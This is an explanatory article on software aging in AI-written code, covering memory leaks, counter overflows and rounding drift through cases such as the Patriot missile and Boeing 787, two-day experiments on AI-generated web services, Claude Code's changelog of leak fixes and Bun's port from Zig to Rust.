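# Overseeing AI-written code for defects that only surface over long runtimes

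## How software fails slowly

Software aging is the gradual loss of performance or stability in a program as it keeps running. A common cause is a memory leak, in which the program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Suppose a web service with 4 GB of memory leaks 1 KB per request and handles 50 requests a second. It leaks 180 MB an hour and runs out of memory in a little over 22 hours. A pre-release test suite that makes 200 requests would leak only 200 KB, so the service would answer every request correctly and pass.

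AI models can write code with defects that surface only after it has run for a long time, and they produce code faster than people can read it. Their code might age worse than human code, or it might age at the same rate but be produced in larger amounts. Either way, the people responsible for it need a way to find defects that a quick test run does not trigger.

The term "software aging" has two meanings. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, use it for degradation during continuous operation. Other writers use it for code that becomes harder to maintain as programmers change it over the years. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) calls the first "runtime aging" and the second "evolutionary aging". A program can suffer runtime aging even if nobody changes its code, because the memory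 in use, the number of open files, the value in a counter and the error in a running total can all change as it runs. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, list leaks, fragmented memory and accumulated errors among the usual causes.

Langner and Andrzejak (2013) cite an estimate that defects that surface only over long runtimes make up about 1% of the malfunctions discovered in large open-source projects. The estimate predates AI coding tools. It also covers only reported bugs, and these defects are hard to notice, so it is probably too low. Langner and Andrzejak also point out that these bugs are expensive once the software is in use, because operators schedule restarts to work around them and programmers struggle to trace the cause.

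### Running time and scale

Aging is easy to confuse with the problem of software that works on a small job but fails on a big one. A short test misses both, but exposing them requires different tests, so it helps to sort the common defects by what triggers them.

| Defect | What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource leak | The program acquires memory, a file, a connection or a process and never releases it | Running time |
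| Unbounded state | A cache or list that the program can still reach grows without limit | Running time |
| Counter overflow | A count passes the largest number its storage can hold | Running time |
| Rounding drift | A tiny arithmetic error grows with every step or clock tick | Running time |
| Slow algorithm | The work grows much faster than the amount of data | Scale |
| Repeated queries | The program asks a database once per item when one request would do | Scale |
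| Lock contention | Tasks queue for something that only one of them may use at a time | Scale |

A program that looks for duplicates by comparing every record with every other makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 records and about 500 billion for a million. At ten million comparisons a second, the larger job takes nearly 14 hours. The time spent on repeated queries grows more slowly. If a page looks up each customer separately and each lookup takes a millisecond, the page takes 10 milliseconds for 10 customers and 10 seconds for 10,000. Lock contention depends on traffic. If every request must hold the same lock for 2 milliseconds, the service can't handle more than 500 requests a second, however many processors it has, and a test with a single user won't show any waiting. Programmers call a slowdown like these a performance regression when a change to existing software causes it and the outputs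 stay correct.

Defects caused by running time are harder to separate from defects caused by scale than the table suggests. The leak in the opening example grows with the number of requests rather than with time. At 500 requests a second it would fill 4 GB in 2.2 hours, and at one request a second it would take 46 days. Conversely, a slow query over a database table that gains rows every day will get worse for months even if the program itself does not degrade as it runs. A rough way to tell the two apart is to restart the program with the same data and load. If it recovers, the cause was running time; if it is slow again within a minute, the cause was scale. This test can mislead, because a program may keep its unbounded state on disk, where a restart does not clear it.

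Overflow faults, too, can depend on either running time or input values. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Arnold's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* traces the loss to guidance software that tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it. The fault depended on velocity rather than running time, so a single run with a large enough velocity would have revealed it.

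### Why garbage collection does not prevent leaks

Programs can leak memory even in languages that free it automatically, such as Java, JavaScript and Python. In these languages, a garbage collector finds and reclaims memory that the program no longer needs, but it can miss some.

MDN's *Memory management*, a reference guide for JavaScript programmers, notes that whether a program still needs a piece of memory is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. For example, if a program will read an object only after some calculation ends, a garbage collector would have to know whether the calculation ever ends to know whether the program still needs the object. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether a calculation ends.

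A garbage collector cannot generally determine whether a program will use an object again, so it checks whether the program can still reach it. A modern JavaScript collector starts from a set of roots, such as the global object, and follows every reference from one object to the next. It keeps every object it reaches and frees the rest. Freeing an unreachable object is safe because the program has no way to get back to it, but the collector also has to keep any reachable object that the program will never use again.

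Suppose the web service now saves each answer in a dictionary under the request's ID, in case the same request comes again. No ID ever repeats. A global variable refers to the dictionary, so every entry stays reachable and the garbage collector correctly keeps them all. At 1 KB per entry, the service fills its 4 GB in the same 22 hours.

Oracle's *Troubleshoot Memory Leaks* describes references that a program holds unintentionally as Java's equivalent of a memory leak, and warns that slow leaks are especially hard to detect. There is still some reason to keep calling these cases "unbounded state". When a program has lost every reference to a block of memory, a tool can flag the block as a mistake, but data that the program can still reach might be there on purpose. While it is growing, a cache that levels off after an hour looks exactly like one that never stops growing.

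A program can slow down gradually as its heap (the pool of memory from which it allocates objects) fills up. As space runs short, the garbage collector runs more often and recovers less. By default, Oracle's Java runtime throws an out-of-memory error once collection takes more than about 98% of the time and recovers less than 2% of the heap over five collections in a row, and by then users will have had a slow service for some time.

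Even with garbage collection, a program normally has to close files and connections itself. Hooks that run cleanup when the collector frees an object are a poor substitute because, according to MDN, they may run late or never.

### The Patriot's clock

A slow-accumulating fault is an error too small to notice at each step that adds up to a failure. The best-documented case, which did not involve a leak, occurred on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, when an American Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, explained the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

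After the Patriot's radar first detects a missile, the software uses the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate a "range gate", the patch of sky where the radar should look next. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second since the computer started, and the software multiplied that count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds.

In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, much as one third has none in decimal. It runs 0.000110011001100... without end. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored number kept 23 binary digits after the point, which makes it too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. The error per tick is therefore about 0.000000095 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and

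3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO reported that the range gate was off by 55 meters after 8 hours, 137 meters after 20 hours and 687 meters after 100 hours. (The last figure implies a missile speed of about 2,000 meters a second. At the 1,676 meters a second that Arnold uses, the shift is about 575 meters.) Israeli crews had measured a 20% shift of the gate after 8 hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which took about 20 hours because the shift grows in proportion to time. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

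Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same one part in a million, the difference between them is also wrong by one part in a million, which is negligible. But to cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result was off by the whole accumulated error of 0.34 seconds. The new routine was correct, but using it in only some of those places turned a harmless rounding error into one that grew with every hour of operation.

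The Patriot was designed to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one site. When the Israeli data arrived on February 11, Army officials considered it an unusual case because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They did correct the software, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. GAO reports that an endurance test followed, to check that long runs caused no other problems.

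### The Boeing 787's 248 days

The Patriot's error grew steadily, and the Israeli crews could see it growing. A counter overflow gives no such warning, because the count is correct until it exceeds the largest value the counter can store.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2015) issued a directive for the Boeing 787 after learning that an airplane powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow at that point, putting all the units into failsafe mode simultaneously. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control of the airplane. The directive does not give the counter's size, but 248 days is consistent with a common choice, a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2^31 counts, or 248.6 days.

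The airplane has six of these units. Spare units normally protect against the failure of one, but all six run the same software, so if they start counting together, they will presumably reach the limit together and the spares won't help. Redundancy generally has this weakness against software faults that depend on running time.

Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, according to an FAA notice quoted in HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. Airlines first had to switch off each airplane's power at least every 120 days, which the FAA estimated would take an hour and cost $85. A later directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), required them to install new software.

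### How people check code, and how much there is to check

Human programmers wrote the Patriot and 787 software, and specialists reviewed it. Much new code now comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit, run and submit code over many steps with little human input. An agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main codebase. Unit tests usually run at the same stage. Each is a short automatic check that a piece of code gives the expected output for a chosen input.

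Developers also use tests to train the models. With a test-based reward, a model receives a positive training signal when its code passes a set of tests. The leaking service from the opening example would receive the full reward.

Other methods examine the program as it runs. Profiling measures how much time and memory each part of the program uses. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail.

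This oversight has to keep pace with a growing amount of code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before their organization adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

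However, records of actual work suggest the same thing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms and used the firms' different adoption dates to estimate the effect of AI tools. Agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain led to more finished software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

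One response is to have AI review the code too. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Whether that is wise depends on what the agents can catch. It is part of a wider problem that AI researchers call scalable oversight, which is how people with limited attention can supervise AI work too large or too difficult to check directly. Slow defects make this harder because even a reviewer with unlimited time to read the code would still have to work out what it does on its four-millionth request.

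## Experiments that ran AI-generated services for two days

The most direct way to find out whether a program ages is to leave it running and watch. In October 2025 Santos and colleagues ran four AI-written web services for 50 hours each. In August 2026 Santos and colleagues published a larger study in which they ran twelve services for 48 hours each, searched the source code for causes, and ran three human-written programs for comparison.

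Both studies used four tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can write correct and secure backend services: a converter that merges images into an animated GIF, a credit card service that stores pairs of phone and card numbers, a monitor that lists the processes running on a server, and an uptime checker that reports whether another service is online. In the 2025 study, Bolt, a platform that builds applications from a written prompt, wrote all four programs in JavaScript. In the 2026 study, Bolt wrote the JavaScript versions, ChatGPT 5 wrote Python versions and Gemini 3.0 wrote Rust versions. Rust made a useful contrast with the other two languages because it has no garbage collector. Its compiler determines in advance which part of the program owns each piece of memory.

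All twelve services had passed ordinary functional tests before their long runs. In the 2026 study, the researchers discarded any program that failed and generated another, and they never repaired code by hand.

A second computer then sent requests to each service using Apache JMeter, a load-testing tool, with ten threads working through a fixed rotation of requests. JMeter recorded response time and throughput (requests completed per second), while a script on the server, which had 16 GB of memory, recorded memory use.

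### Finding a trend in noisy readings

Memory readings fluctuate, so both studies used two standard statistics. The Mann-Kendall test checks whether later readings tend to be higher than earlier ones, and Sen's slope estimates how fast they rise.

Suppose a server's memory use, read once an hour, is 500, 503, 502, 506 and 509 MB. Five readings make ten pairs. The later reading is higher in nine of them and lower in one (503, then 502). The Mann-Kendall statistic, S, is the number of rises minus the number of falls:

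S = 9 − 1 = 8.

If memory had no trend and the readings were independent, all 120 possible orders of these five numbers would be equally likely. Five of those orders give an S of 8 or more, so a rise this consistent would happen by luck about 4% of the time. If the test also counts falls as trends, the chance doubles to about 8%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

Nobody lists all the orders for a longer series. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from an American national laboratory, gives the usual shortcut for more than ten readings, which is to compare S with its standard deviation. With n readings and no ties, the variance of S is

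n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18.

Sen's slope uses the same ten pairs. The rise from 500 to 509 over four hours gives a slope of 2.25 MB an hour, and the drop from 503 to 502 gives −1. In order, the ten slopes are −1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.25, 3, 3, 3.5 and 4, and Sen's slope is their median, 2.125 MB an hour. A single outlier has little effect on the median. If the last reading had been 900 instead of 509, Sen's slope would have risen only to 3.5, while the slope of an ordinary best-fit line would have jumped from about 2 to about 80.

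The Mann-Kendall test compares every pair of readings and counts whether the later one is higher or lower, ignoring the size of the difference. It becomes more sensitive as the number of readings grows. With 48 readings, about 60% of the pairs have to move in the same direction for a trend to be significant. With 1,000 readings, or about one every three minutes for two days, 52% is enough. A long run can therefore produce a highly significant trend that is too small to matter.

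### Memory rose in eleven of twelve combinations

In the 2025 study, memory use grew in all four services. It grew by 37.7 MB an hour in the credit card service and by between 2.1 and 5.5 MB an hour in the others. The table below gives the results from 2026, in MB per hour, along with those for the human-written programs tested in the same way.

| Service | JavaScript (Bolt) | Python (ChatGPT) | Rust (Gemini) | Python (human-written) |
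|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 1.86 | 2.15 | 1.40 | none tested |
| Image converter | 4.41 | 3.74 | 0.40 (not significant) | 8.24 |
| Process monitor | 1.33 | 2.32 | 1.61 | 3.26 |
| Uptime checker | 1.73 | 2.81 | 2.07 | 5.04 |

Of the twelve AI-written services, only the Rust image converter showed no significant rise in memory use. The JavaScript converter grew fastest, at 4.41 MB an hour, or about 106 MB a day. If that rate stayed constant, it would fill the server's 14 GB of free memory in a little over four months. The JavaScript monitor, the slowest of the significant cases, would take over 14 months. A team that deploys a new version every week would never notice the growth in either service, because each deployment restarts the program. But many services run with much less memory than this server had. With 500 MB to spare, the JavaScript converter would last less than five days.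 The 2025 credit card service would have used up 14 GB in about 15 days.

That service grew 20 times as fast as the JavaScript credit card service of 2026. The 2025 study set JMeter's request interval to 0.01 seconds and the 2026 study set it to 0.1 seconds, which could have multiplied the number of requests by ten at most. The rest of the difference presumably comes from differences between the two programs or, if the programs were similar, from variation between runs. The table is not a reliable ranking of languages or models, because each study tested only one program per combination and ran it once, and an AI model given the same prompt twice will often write different code.

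The Python column is also less independent than it looks. *A Case Study on Software Aging in LLM-Generated Python Applications* (Costa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reported on four ChatGPT-written services in May, and their memory slopes match the August ones almost to the last digit, so these appear to be the same runs.

In 2026, response times rose significantly in eight of the twelve combinations, and throughput fell significantly in seven. Seven services got worse on memory use, response time and throughput: three in JavaScript, three in Rust and one in Python. Memory use also grew in the other three Python services, but they did not slow down.

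Most of the slowdowns were tiny. The response time of the Rust credit card service rose by 0.000072 milliseconds an hour, which comes to about 3.5 microseconds over the whole run. The JavaScript monitor slowed by about 7 milliseconds over 48 hours. The Rust image converter had by far the steepest slope, 71 milliseconds an hour, but Santos and colleagues attribute it largely to an isolated spike. (That is a little odd, since a median should shrug off a brief spike. Perhaps this one lasted a while.)

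The 2025 response times also changed little. According to the paper's text, the image converter slowed by 769.58 milliseconds an hour, but the figure in the tables is 0.77. The smaller number must be right, because the larger one would have added 38 seconds by the end of the run to a response time that averaged 2.6 seconds. The credit card service and the uptime checker got slightly faster.

The 2025 process monitor's response time fell during the first 20 hours, so an overnight test would have shown an improvement. But response time then rose from around hour 25 until the end of the experiment.

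### What the code review found

Santos and colleagues then searched the twelve AI-written programs for causes of aging. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep, LeakAudit and SlowQL, four static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it. Such tools often need custom rules to catch aging faults, so the researchers added an AI review using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two agents read the same code, one as a specialist in the language or framework and the other as a general reviewer. A third agent checked their findings, dropped those unrelated to performance or resources, and sorted the rest. A fault counted as a supported cause of aging only if its trigger could recur, each occurrence left something behind, and nothing cleaned up or limited the buildup.

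Six of the twelve programs had a fault of this kind. Three more had faults that would cause aging only under certain conditions, such as when an external command hangs and leaves its process behind. In the last three, the review found inefficiencies that would not get worse over time.

The most common cause supported by the evidence was stored data that grew without limit. The Python and Rust credit card services kept every pair of numbers in memory, with no deletion, size limit or expiry date. All three uptime checkers accumulated records of services in the same way, some in memory and some in a database. The JavaScript image converter had a different problem. It deleted uploaded images after a successful conversion, but when a conversion failed, its error handler returned an error message without deleting them. A functional test of a failed conversion can still pass, because the error message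 is correct.

Santos and colleagues rate the match between code and behavior as strong for five programs, which seems generous. The credit card services may have stopped accumulating data early in the run, because JMeter kept sending the same limited set of values and storing a pair of numbers again adds no data. The researchers acknowledge that their workload may have limited this accumulation. The converter's abandoned files fill the disk and explain its growing memory use only indirectly. The Rust monitor got worse on all three measures, although the review found no aging fault in it.

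So the faults in the code are real, but they may not have caused the rise in memory use in these runs. Real users would also submit new card numbers every day, so the credit card services could age faster in use than they did in the laboratory.

### The human-written programs

For three of the four tasks, the researchers found a Python program on GitHub that did roughly the same job. The human-written process monitor gained memory 1.4 times as fast as its AI-written counterpart, the uptime checker 1.8 times and the image converter 2.2 times. The human-written monitor and uptime checker also lost speed and throughput, while the AI-written Python versions did not. The human-written uptime checker's responses slowed by 4.1 milliseconds an hour, or nearly 200 milliseconds over the run, against an average response time of 172 milliseconds. Apart from the Rust converter, which had a spike, no AI-written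 service in the 2026 study slowed down nearly as much.

Santos and colleagues chose these programs because they were similar in behavior, number of endpoints and length, but the programs differed in libraries, storage and design. The researchers call the comparison exploratory.

The human-written programs may also have handled more requests. A JMeter thread waits for a reply before it sends its next request, so ten threads can have at most ten requests in progress, and a faster service handles more requests in the same time. Costa and colleagues give an average response time of 13.5 seconds for the AI-written Python converter, which limits it to 0.74 requests a second. The human-written converter took 6.4 seconds and completed 1.57 requests a second. It handled at least twice as many requests while its memory use grew 2.2 times as fast. Memory growth per request was therefore nearly the same,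 at about 1.5 KB for the human-written converter and at least 1.4 KB for the AI-written one.

The same arithmetic reverses the result for the process monitor, where the AI-written version gained more memory per request. That version took 258 milliseconds per response, so it could complete at most 39 requests a second, while the human-written version completed 66. The result does not reverse for the uptime checker, because the human-written version was slower and still gained memory faster.

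This adjustment only makes sense if memory grows with the number of requests rather than with elapsed time, and the data do not show which it was. Still, it weakens the case that the human-written programs aged faster. Both kinds of program aged, at rates of the same order, so these results do not support the view that AI-written code ages worse than human code.

### Did the services cause the growth?

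The memory figures in both studies describe the whole server. Santos and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a service can spread its memory over several processes and shared areas, which makes it hard to tell which memory belongs to which service. They acknowledge that the figures therefore can't prove that any particular program leaked.

*On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging* (Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues, 2013) shows how much it can matter whether a leak test measures the whole system or only the program. The researchers wrote a program that kept requesting and releasing blocks of memory, and made 0%, 0.5% or 1% of the releases fail, so they knew when it leaked. The system's free memory declined in every case, so the Mann-Kendall test reported a trend almost all the time, even without a leak. The test was much more accurate on the program's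 own memory, although it still gave false alarms under heavy load and needed a fairly long record to be reliable. Both studies of AI-written services cite this paper as a reason for caution, but both measured the whole system.

Memory use on a server can grow over two days without any fault in the service. The monitoring script is a long-running Python program, and its own memory use can grow. The operating system also keeps the contents of recently used files in spare memory, called the page cache, and frees that memory when programs need it. The script used the psutil library, whose *Glossary* describes a large page cache as healthy. Some of the growth could be cache, depending on which of psutil's figures the script recorded.

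Neither study reports running the script on an idle server for 48 hours, which would have shown how much memory use grows without the services. Some of the measured growth may come from the machine rather than the programs, since nine of the eleven significant slopes lie between 1.3 and 2.8 MB an hour, for programs that do quite different jobs in three languages. But the Rust converter gained only 0.4 MB an hour on a similar set-up, and background growth that depended on time should have appeared there too. Growth that depended on the number of requests, such as from log files in the cache, might not have, because image conversion is slow and the converter probably handled few requests.

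Both studies of AI-written services report p-values of nearly zero, which probably overstate the certainty of the trends. The Mann-Kendall test assumes independent readings, and PNNL says that samples should be far enough apart in time to be uncorrelated, but a server's memory use barely changes within a few seconds. In the simulations in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (2024), the standard test reported far too many trends in trendless series where each value resembled the one before. Neither study describes a correction for this.

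Running many tests at once also produces false alarms, but that can't explain much here. The 2026 study ran 36 tests on AI-written services and found 26 significant results, while a 5% cutoff would yield about two by chance. The 2025 credit card service gained roughly 1.5 GB in 50 hours, which is enough to show without a statistical test that something on that server was growing.

### A stricter study of different software

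Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, dealt with several of these problems. They studied serving engines, the programs that load a language model onto a graphics processor and use it to answer requests, rather than AI-written code. They did six runs of 36 hours each, for a total of 216 hours.

All six runs used the same model and type of graphics processor. Four used vLLM, a popular open-source engine, with each of two generations running once on its own and once inside Triton, Nvidia's more general server software. The other two used a plain server without vLLM's optimizations, once overloaded and once at low load. Every five seconds, a script recorded each engine's private memory, which no other process shares and which the system would get back if the engine stopped.

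Cotroneo and Cukic corrected the Mann-Kendall test for the resemblance between neighboring readings. They widened the margin of error on the slope as well. If the correlation between one reading and the next is ρ, they multiplied the variance by

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

Their readings had a ρ of about 0.99, which makes the variance 199 times as large and the margin of error about 14 times as wide. They accepted a trend only when the corrected test and the widened interval agreed. Because they tracked about 34 measurements in each of six runs, they also used a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported trends to 10%.

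Memory growth still appeared in every deployment. The newer vLLM engine on its own leaked 1.8 KB an hour, the plain server 31 KB when overloaded, and the older vLLM engine inside Triton 157 KB. Over 30 days, that adds up to between about 1 and 110 MB, which few operators would care about. Response times stayed almost flat. The engines all ran the same model but leaked at very different rates, so Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the leaks to the software around the model.

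In the low-load run, the plain server received less than a third as many requests as before, but its leak rose from 31 to 103 KB an hour. With only one run of each kind, the increase may be chance, but a leak that depended on requests should have shrunk, so this one may depend on running time rather than scale. Memory use in the older engine inside Triton stayed level for long stretches and then jumped by several megabytes, so a short test could easily have fallen between two jumps and found nothing.

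The slowest significant memory growth in the 2026 study of AI-written services was 1.33 MB an hour, more than eight times the fastest leak that Cotroneo and Cukic found. Small web services may leak more than serving engines do, and some of them handled many more requests. But Santos and colleagues used the same whole-server method on the human-written services and also measured growth of megabytes an hour, so it is plausible that a good part of the growth came from elsewhere on the machine. Recording each service's private memory alongside the server total would separate the two explanations, and Santos and colleagues list process-level monitoring among their next steps.

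## Resource leaks found in AI-written programs in use

The services in the two-day experiments were small, and nobody depended on them. Claude Code, a coding agent, is much larger and has many users, and Anthropic's engineers build it largely with Claude Code itself. A programmer can keep one session open for days while the agent reads files, runs commands and starts other agents, so any memory it fails to release has time to add up.

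Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists about 40 fixes between January 7 and April 18, 2026, for faults that leaked memory or made memory use grow during a session. The table sorts 41 entries by what the program failed to release, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| What stayed in memory | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and data from finished tasks | 10 | Dozens of old copies of the message list |
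| Caches | 9 | A cache of parsed data that grew throughout a session |
| Other records | 5 | The ID of every tool call in a remote session |
| Streams and buffers | 5 | Buffers left over after a server reconnected |
| Event listeners | 4 | Listeners left over after a connection was replaced |
| WebAssembly memory | 3 | The results of parsing code |
| Other | 5 | Several downloads of the same update |

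An event listener is a function that a program registers to run when something happens, such as a message arriving. WebAssembly lets a JavaScript program run compiled code, which usually has to free its own memory.

Claude Code is mainly a JavaScript program, so most of these faults were state that could grow without limit rather than memory the program no longer referenced. In one case, clearing a buffer left the old items in its underlying array, so the garbage collector could not free them. A test that checked only whether the cleared buffer was empty would have passed.

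Many of the leaks were small at each step. One that Anthropic fixed in March added about 35 MB over 1,000 turns of conversation, so a ten-turn test would have leaked only about 350 KB. Another was hard to miss because repeatedly opening and closing the command menu could start overlapping update downloads, which took up tens of gigabytes of memory.

### Interrupted answers and dropped connections

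Two of the leaks are worth following from cause to symptom, because neither depended simply on how long the program had been running.

Claude Code receives a model's answer over the network in pieces. It holds the incoming data in buffers and reads it through a generator, a function that returns one piece at a time. Before version 2.1.74, released on March 12, the program did not free those buffers if the generator stopped early, and its memory use grew without limit. A user could presumably trigger the leak by interrupting the agent halfway through an answer, and each interruption would leave some data in memory. A test that read every answer to the end would not have detected the leak.

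The fault affected only the version of Claude Code that ran on Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Two weeks later, Anthropic fixed a leak in remote sessions that had the same trigger. Like the files left behind by the AI-written image converter, these leaks built up only when something interrupted normal operation.

The other leak involved servers that give Claude Code access to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When one of these servers reconnected, Claude Code failed to release some buffers. Anthropic reported that memory use grew by about 50 MB an hour, or 400 MB over an eight-hour day. That is more than ten times the fastest growth among the twelve AI-written services in the 2026 experiment. The rate must have depended on how often the servers reconnected, so the leak might never have appeared for a user with a stable connection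 or in a long test on a reliable network.

On February 28, Anthropic fixed a leak that occurred in the cache of MCP tools and resources when a server reconnected. On March 26, the changelog listed the same fix in identical words. Perhaps the first fix was incomplete, or a later change undid it.

Something similar may have happened with the cache of parsed data. In February, Anthropic fixed a cache for parsing JSON data, which had grown without limit. In April, it fixed a leak in an LRU cache, which discards the least recently used entries once it is full. That cache had used large JSON inputs as keys. If this was the same cache, the first fix had limited the number of entries but not their size. A cache limited to 1,000 entries can still take up 1 GB if each key is 1 MB.

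### What the number of fixes measures

Three releases between February 20 and March 5 contain 25 of the 41 changelog entries for leak fixes. Most of the leaks are unlikely to have arisen in those two weeks, so someone probably went looking for them. The number of fixes therefore depends heavily on how hard people searched, and a program with no leak fixes in its changelog might be one that nobody has checked.

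The changelog also doesn't show which faults were in AI-written code, or how much code Anthropic added over the period. Without those figures, the leak rate per line is unknown, and there is no similar human-written program to compare it with. Claude Code gained features in almost every release, so forty fixes in about three and a half months may not be many for the amount of code added.

Counting leaks in the changelog would also miss at least one. On January 31, a day after releasing version 2.1.27, Anthropic announced that some users of that version were experiencing memory leaks. According to Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026), the company resolved the problem within an hour of identifying it and told users to update to version 2.1.29. The changelog entry for 2.1.29 mentions only a fix for slow startup when resuming certain sessions, though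 the two problems may have had the same cause.

Leaks kept turning up after April. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, release notes from July, lists a fix for a leak in which Claude Code shortened a long tool output but kept the full version in memory for the rest of the session. Later months are hard to compare with the spring because by November Anthropic (2026) was collapsing long lists of bug fixes on the changelog page.

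Some leaks came from third-party code. In October, Anthropic changed how Claude Code runs a common search command on Macs to avoid a reported memory leak in the operating system's text-matching library. An agent that starts other programs can run out of memory because of faults that nobody would find by reading the agent's code.

Anthropic has also added limits that work even when no one has found the underlying fault. Since March, Claude Code has stopped background commands whose output exceeds 5 GB, and in September Anthropic capped each tool result saved to disk at 1 GB. Such limits can interfere with legitimate work. In late September, Anthropic gave background commands a default time limit of 30 minutes, and three days later restricted it to unattended sessions.

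### Why Bun changed languages

Claude Code runs on Bun, another program for running JavaScript outside a browser, so a leak in Bun can become a leak in Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. The account is unusually detailed, but Sumner has a stake in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

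Leaks were one of the main reasons for the port. Zig has no garbage collector, and programmers usually have to write the cleanup at each place that needs it. Bun mixes this manually managed memory with garbage-collected JavaScript objects, so its programmers had to work out when each piece of memory could safely be freed and make sure to free it exactly once. Sumner calls this a major source of instability, usually in the form of small leaks.

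Five of the 13 bug fixes he lists from the last Zig version, 1.3.14, were for leaks. One leak lost about 6.5 KB each time a program set a session on an encrypted connection. Two happened only after another error, such as a failed memory allocation.

These faults were in the old code, so they are not evidence that AI-written code leaks. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun without AI, but he doesn't say who or what wrote the Zig code added since, so the faults are not clear evidence about human-written code either.

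In Rust, a programmer can define the cleanup for a type once, and it runs automatically whenever a value of that type goes out of use. This prevents many leaks caused by forgetting to release a resource, though a Rust program can still keep data it no longer needs.

### The port and its test suite

The Zig version had more than 535,000 lines of code, not counting comments. Before translating any of it, Claude worked out how long the contents of every field in every data structure had to stay in memory. Then, over 11 days, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The finished change added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices.

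No one could have read all the code closely in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the Zig original, but he also relied on checking that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions for generating the code instead of correcting it by hand.

In one fault that the reviewers caught, Rust's automatic cleanup freed a connection's memory too early. Bun had called a library to close the connection, but the library would close it a moment later and was still using the memory. The library would then have freed the same memory again. The code compiled without errors. The fix turned off automatic cleanup for that object and instead freed the memory in a function that runs once the connection has closed. If that function never ran, the memory would leak.

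Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after the suite passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

This was strong evidence that the new version behaved like the old one in the situations the tests cover. One test even failed because of an improvement. It required Bun to report an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully.

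Passing the test suite was much weaker evidence that the new version did not leak. A large leak had survived in the Zig version even though the suite contained many leak tests and the Bun team ran it on every change with a tool that detects memory errors.

### The leak of 3 MB per build

Bun can bundle a JavaScript project's many files into a few that a browser can load. In the Zig version, each build inside a running program left source text and tables of names in memory after Bun no longer needed them. Sumner built the same 60-module project 2,000 times in one process and measured its memory use.

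| Builds | Zig version (1.3.14) | Rust version (1.4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 1,500 | 5,097 MB | 608 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

Between the first and last rows, the Zig version gained

(6,745 − 1,914) / 1,500 ≈ 3.2 MB per build.

A development server with 4 GB of memory that rebuilt the project once a minute would run out of memory in about 20 hours. A programmer who ran each build as a separate command would never notice the leak, because the operating system reclaims a program's memory when the program exits.

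The Rust version also grew at first. It gained 60 MB between 500 and 1,000 builds, then 22 MB over the next 500, and only 1 MB over the last 500. Someone who stopped the test at 1,000 builds could have mistaken this for a slow leak.

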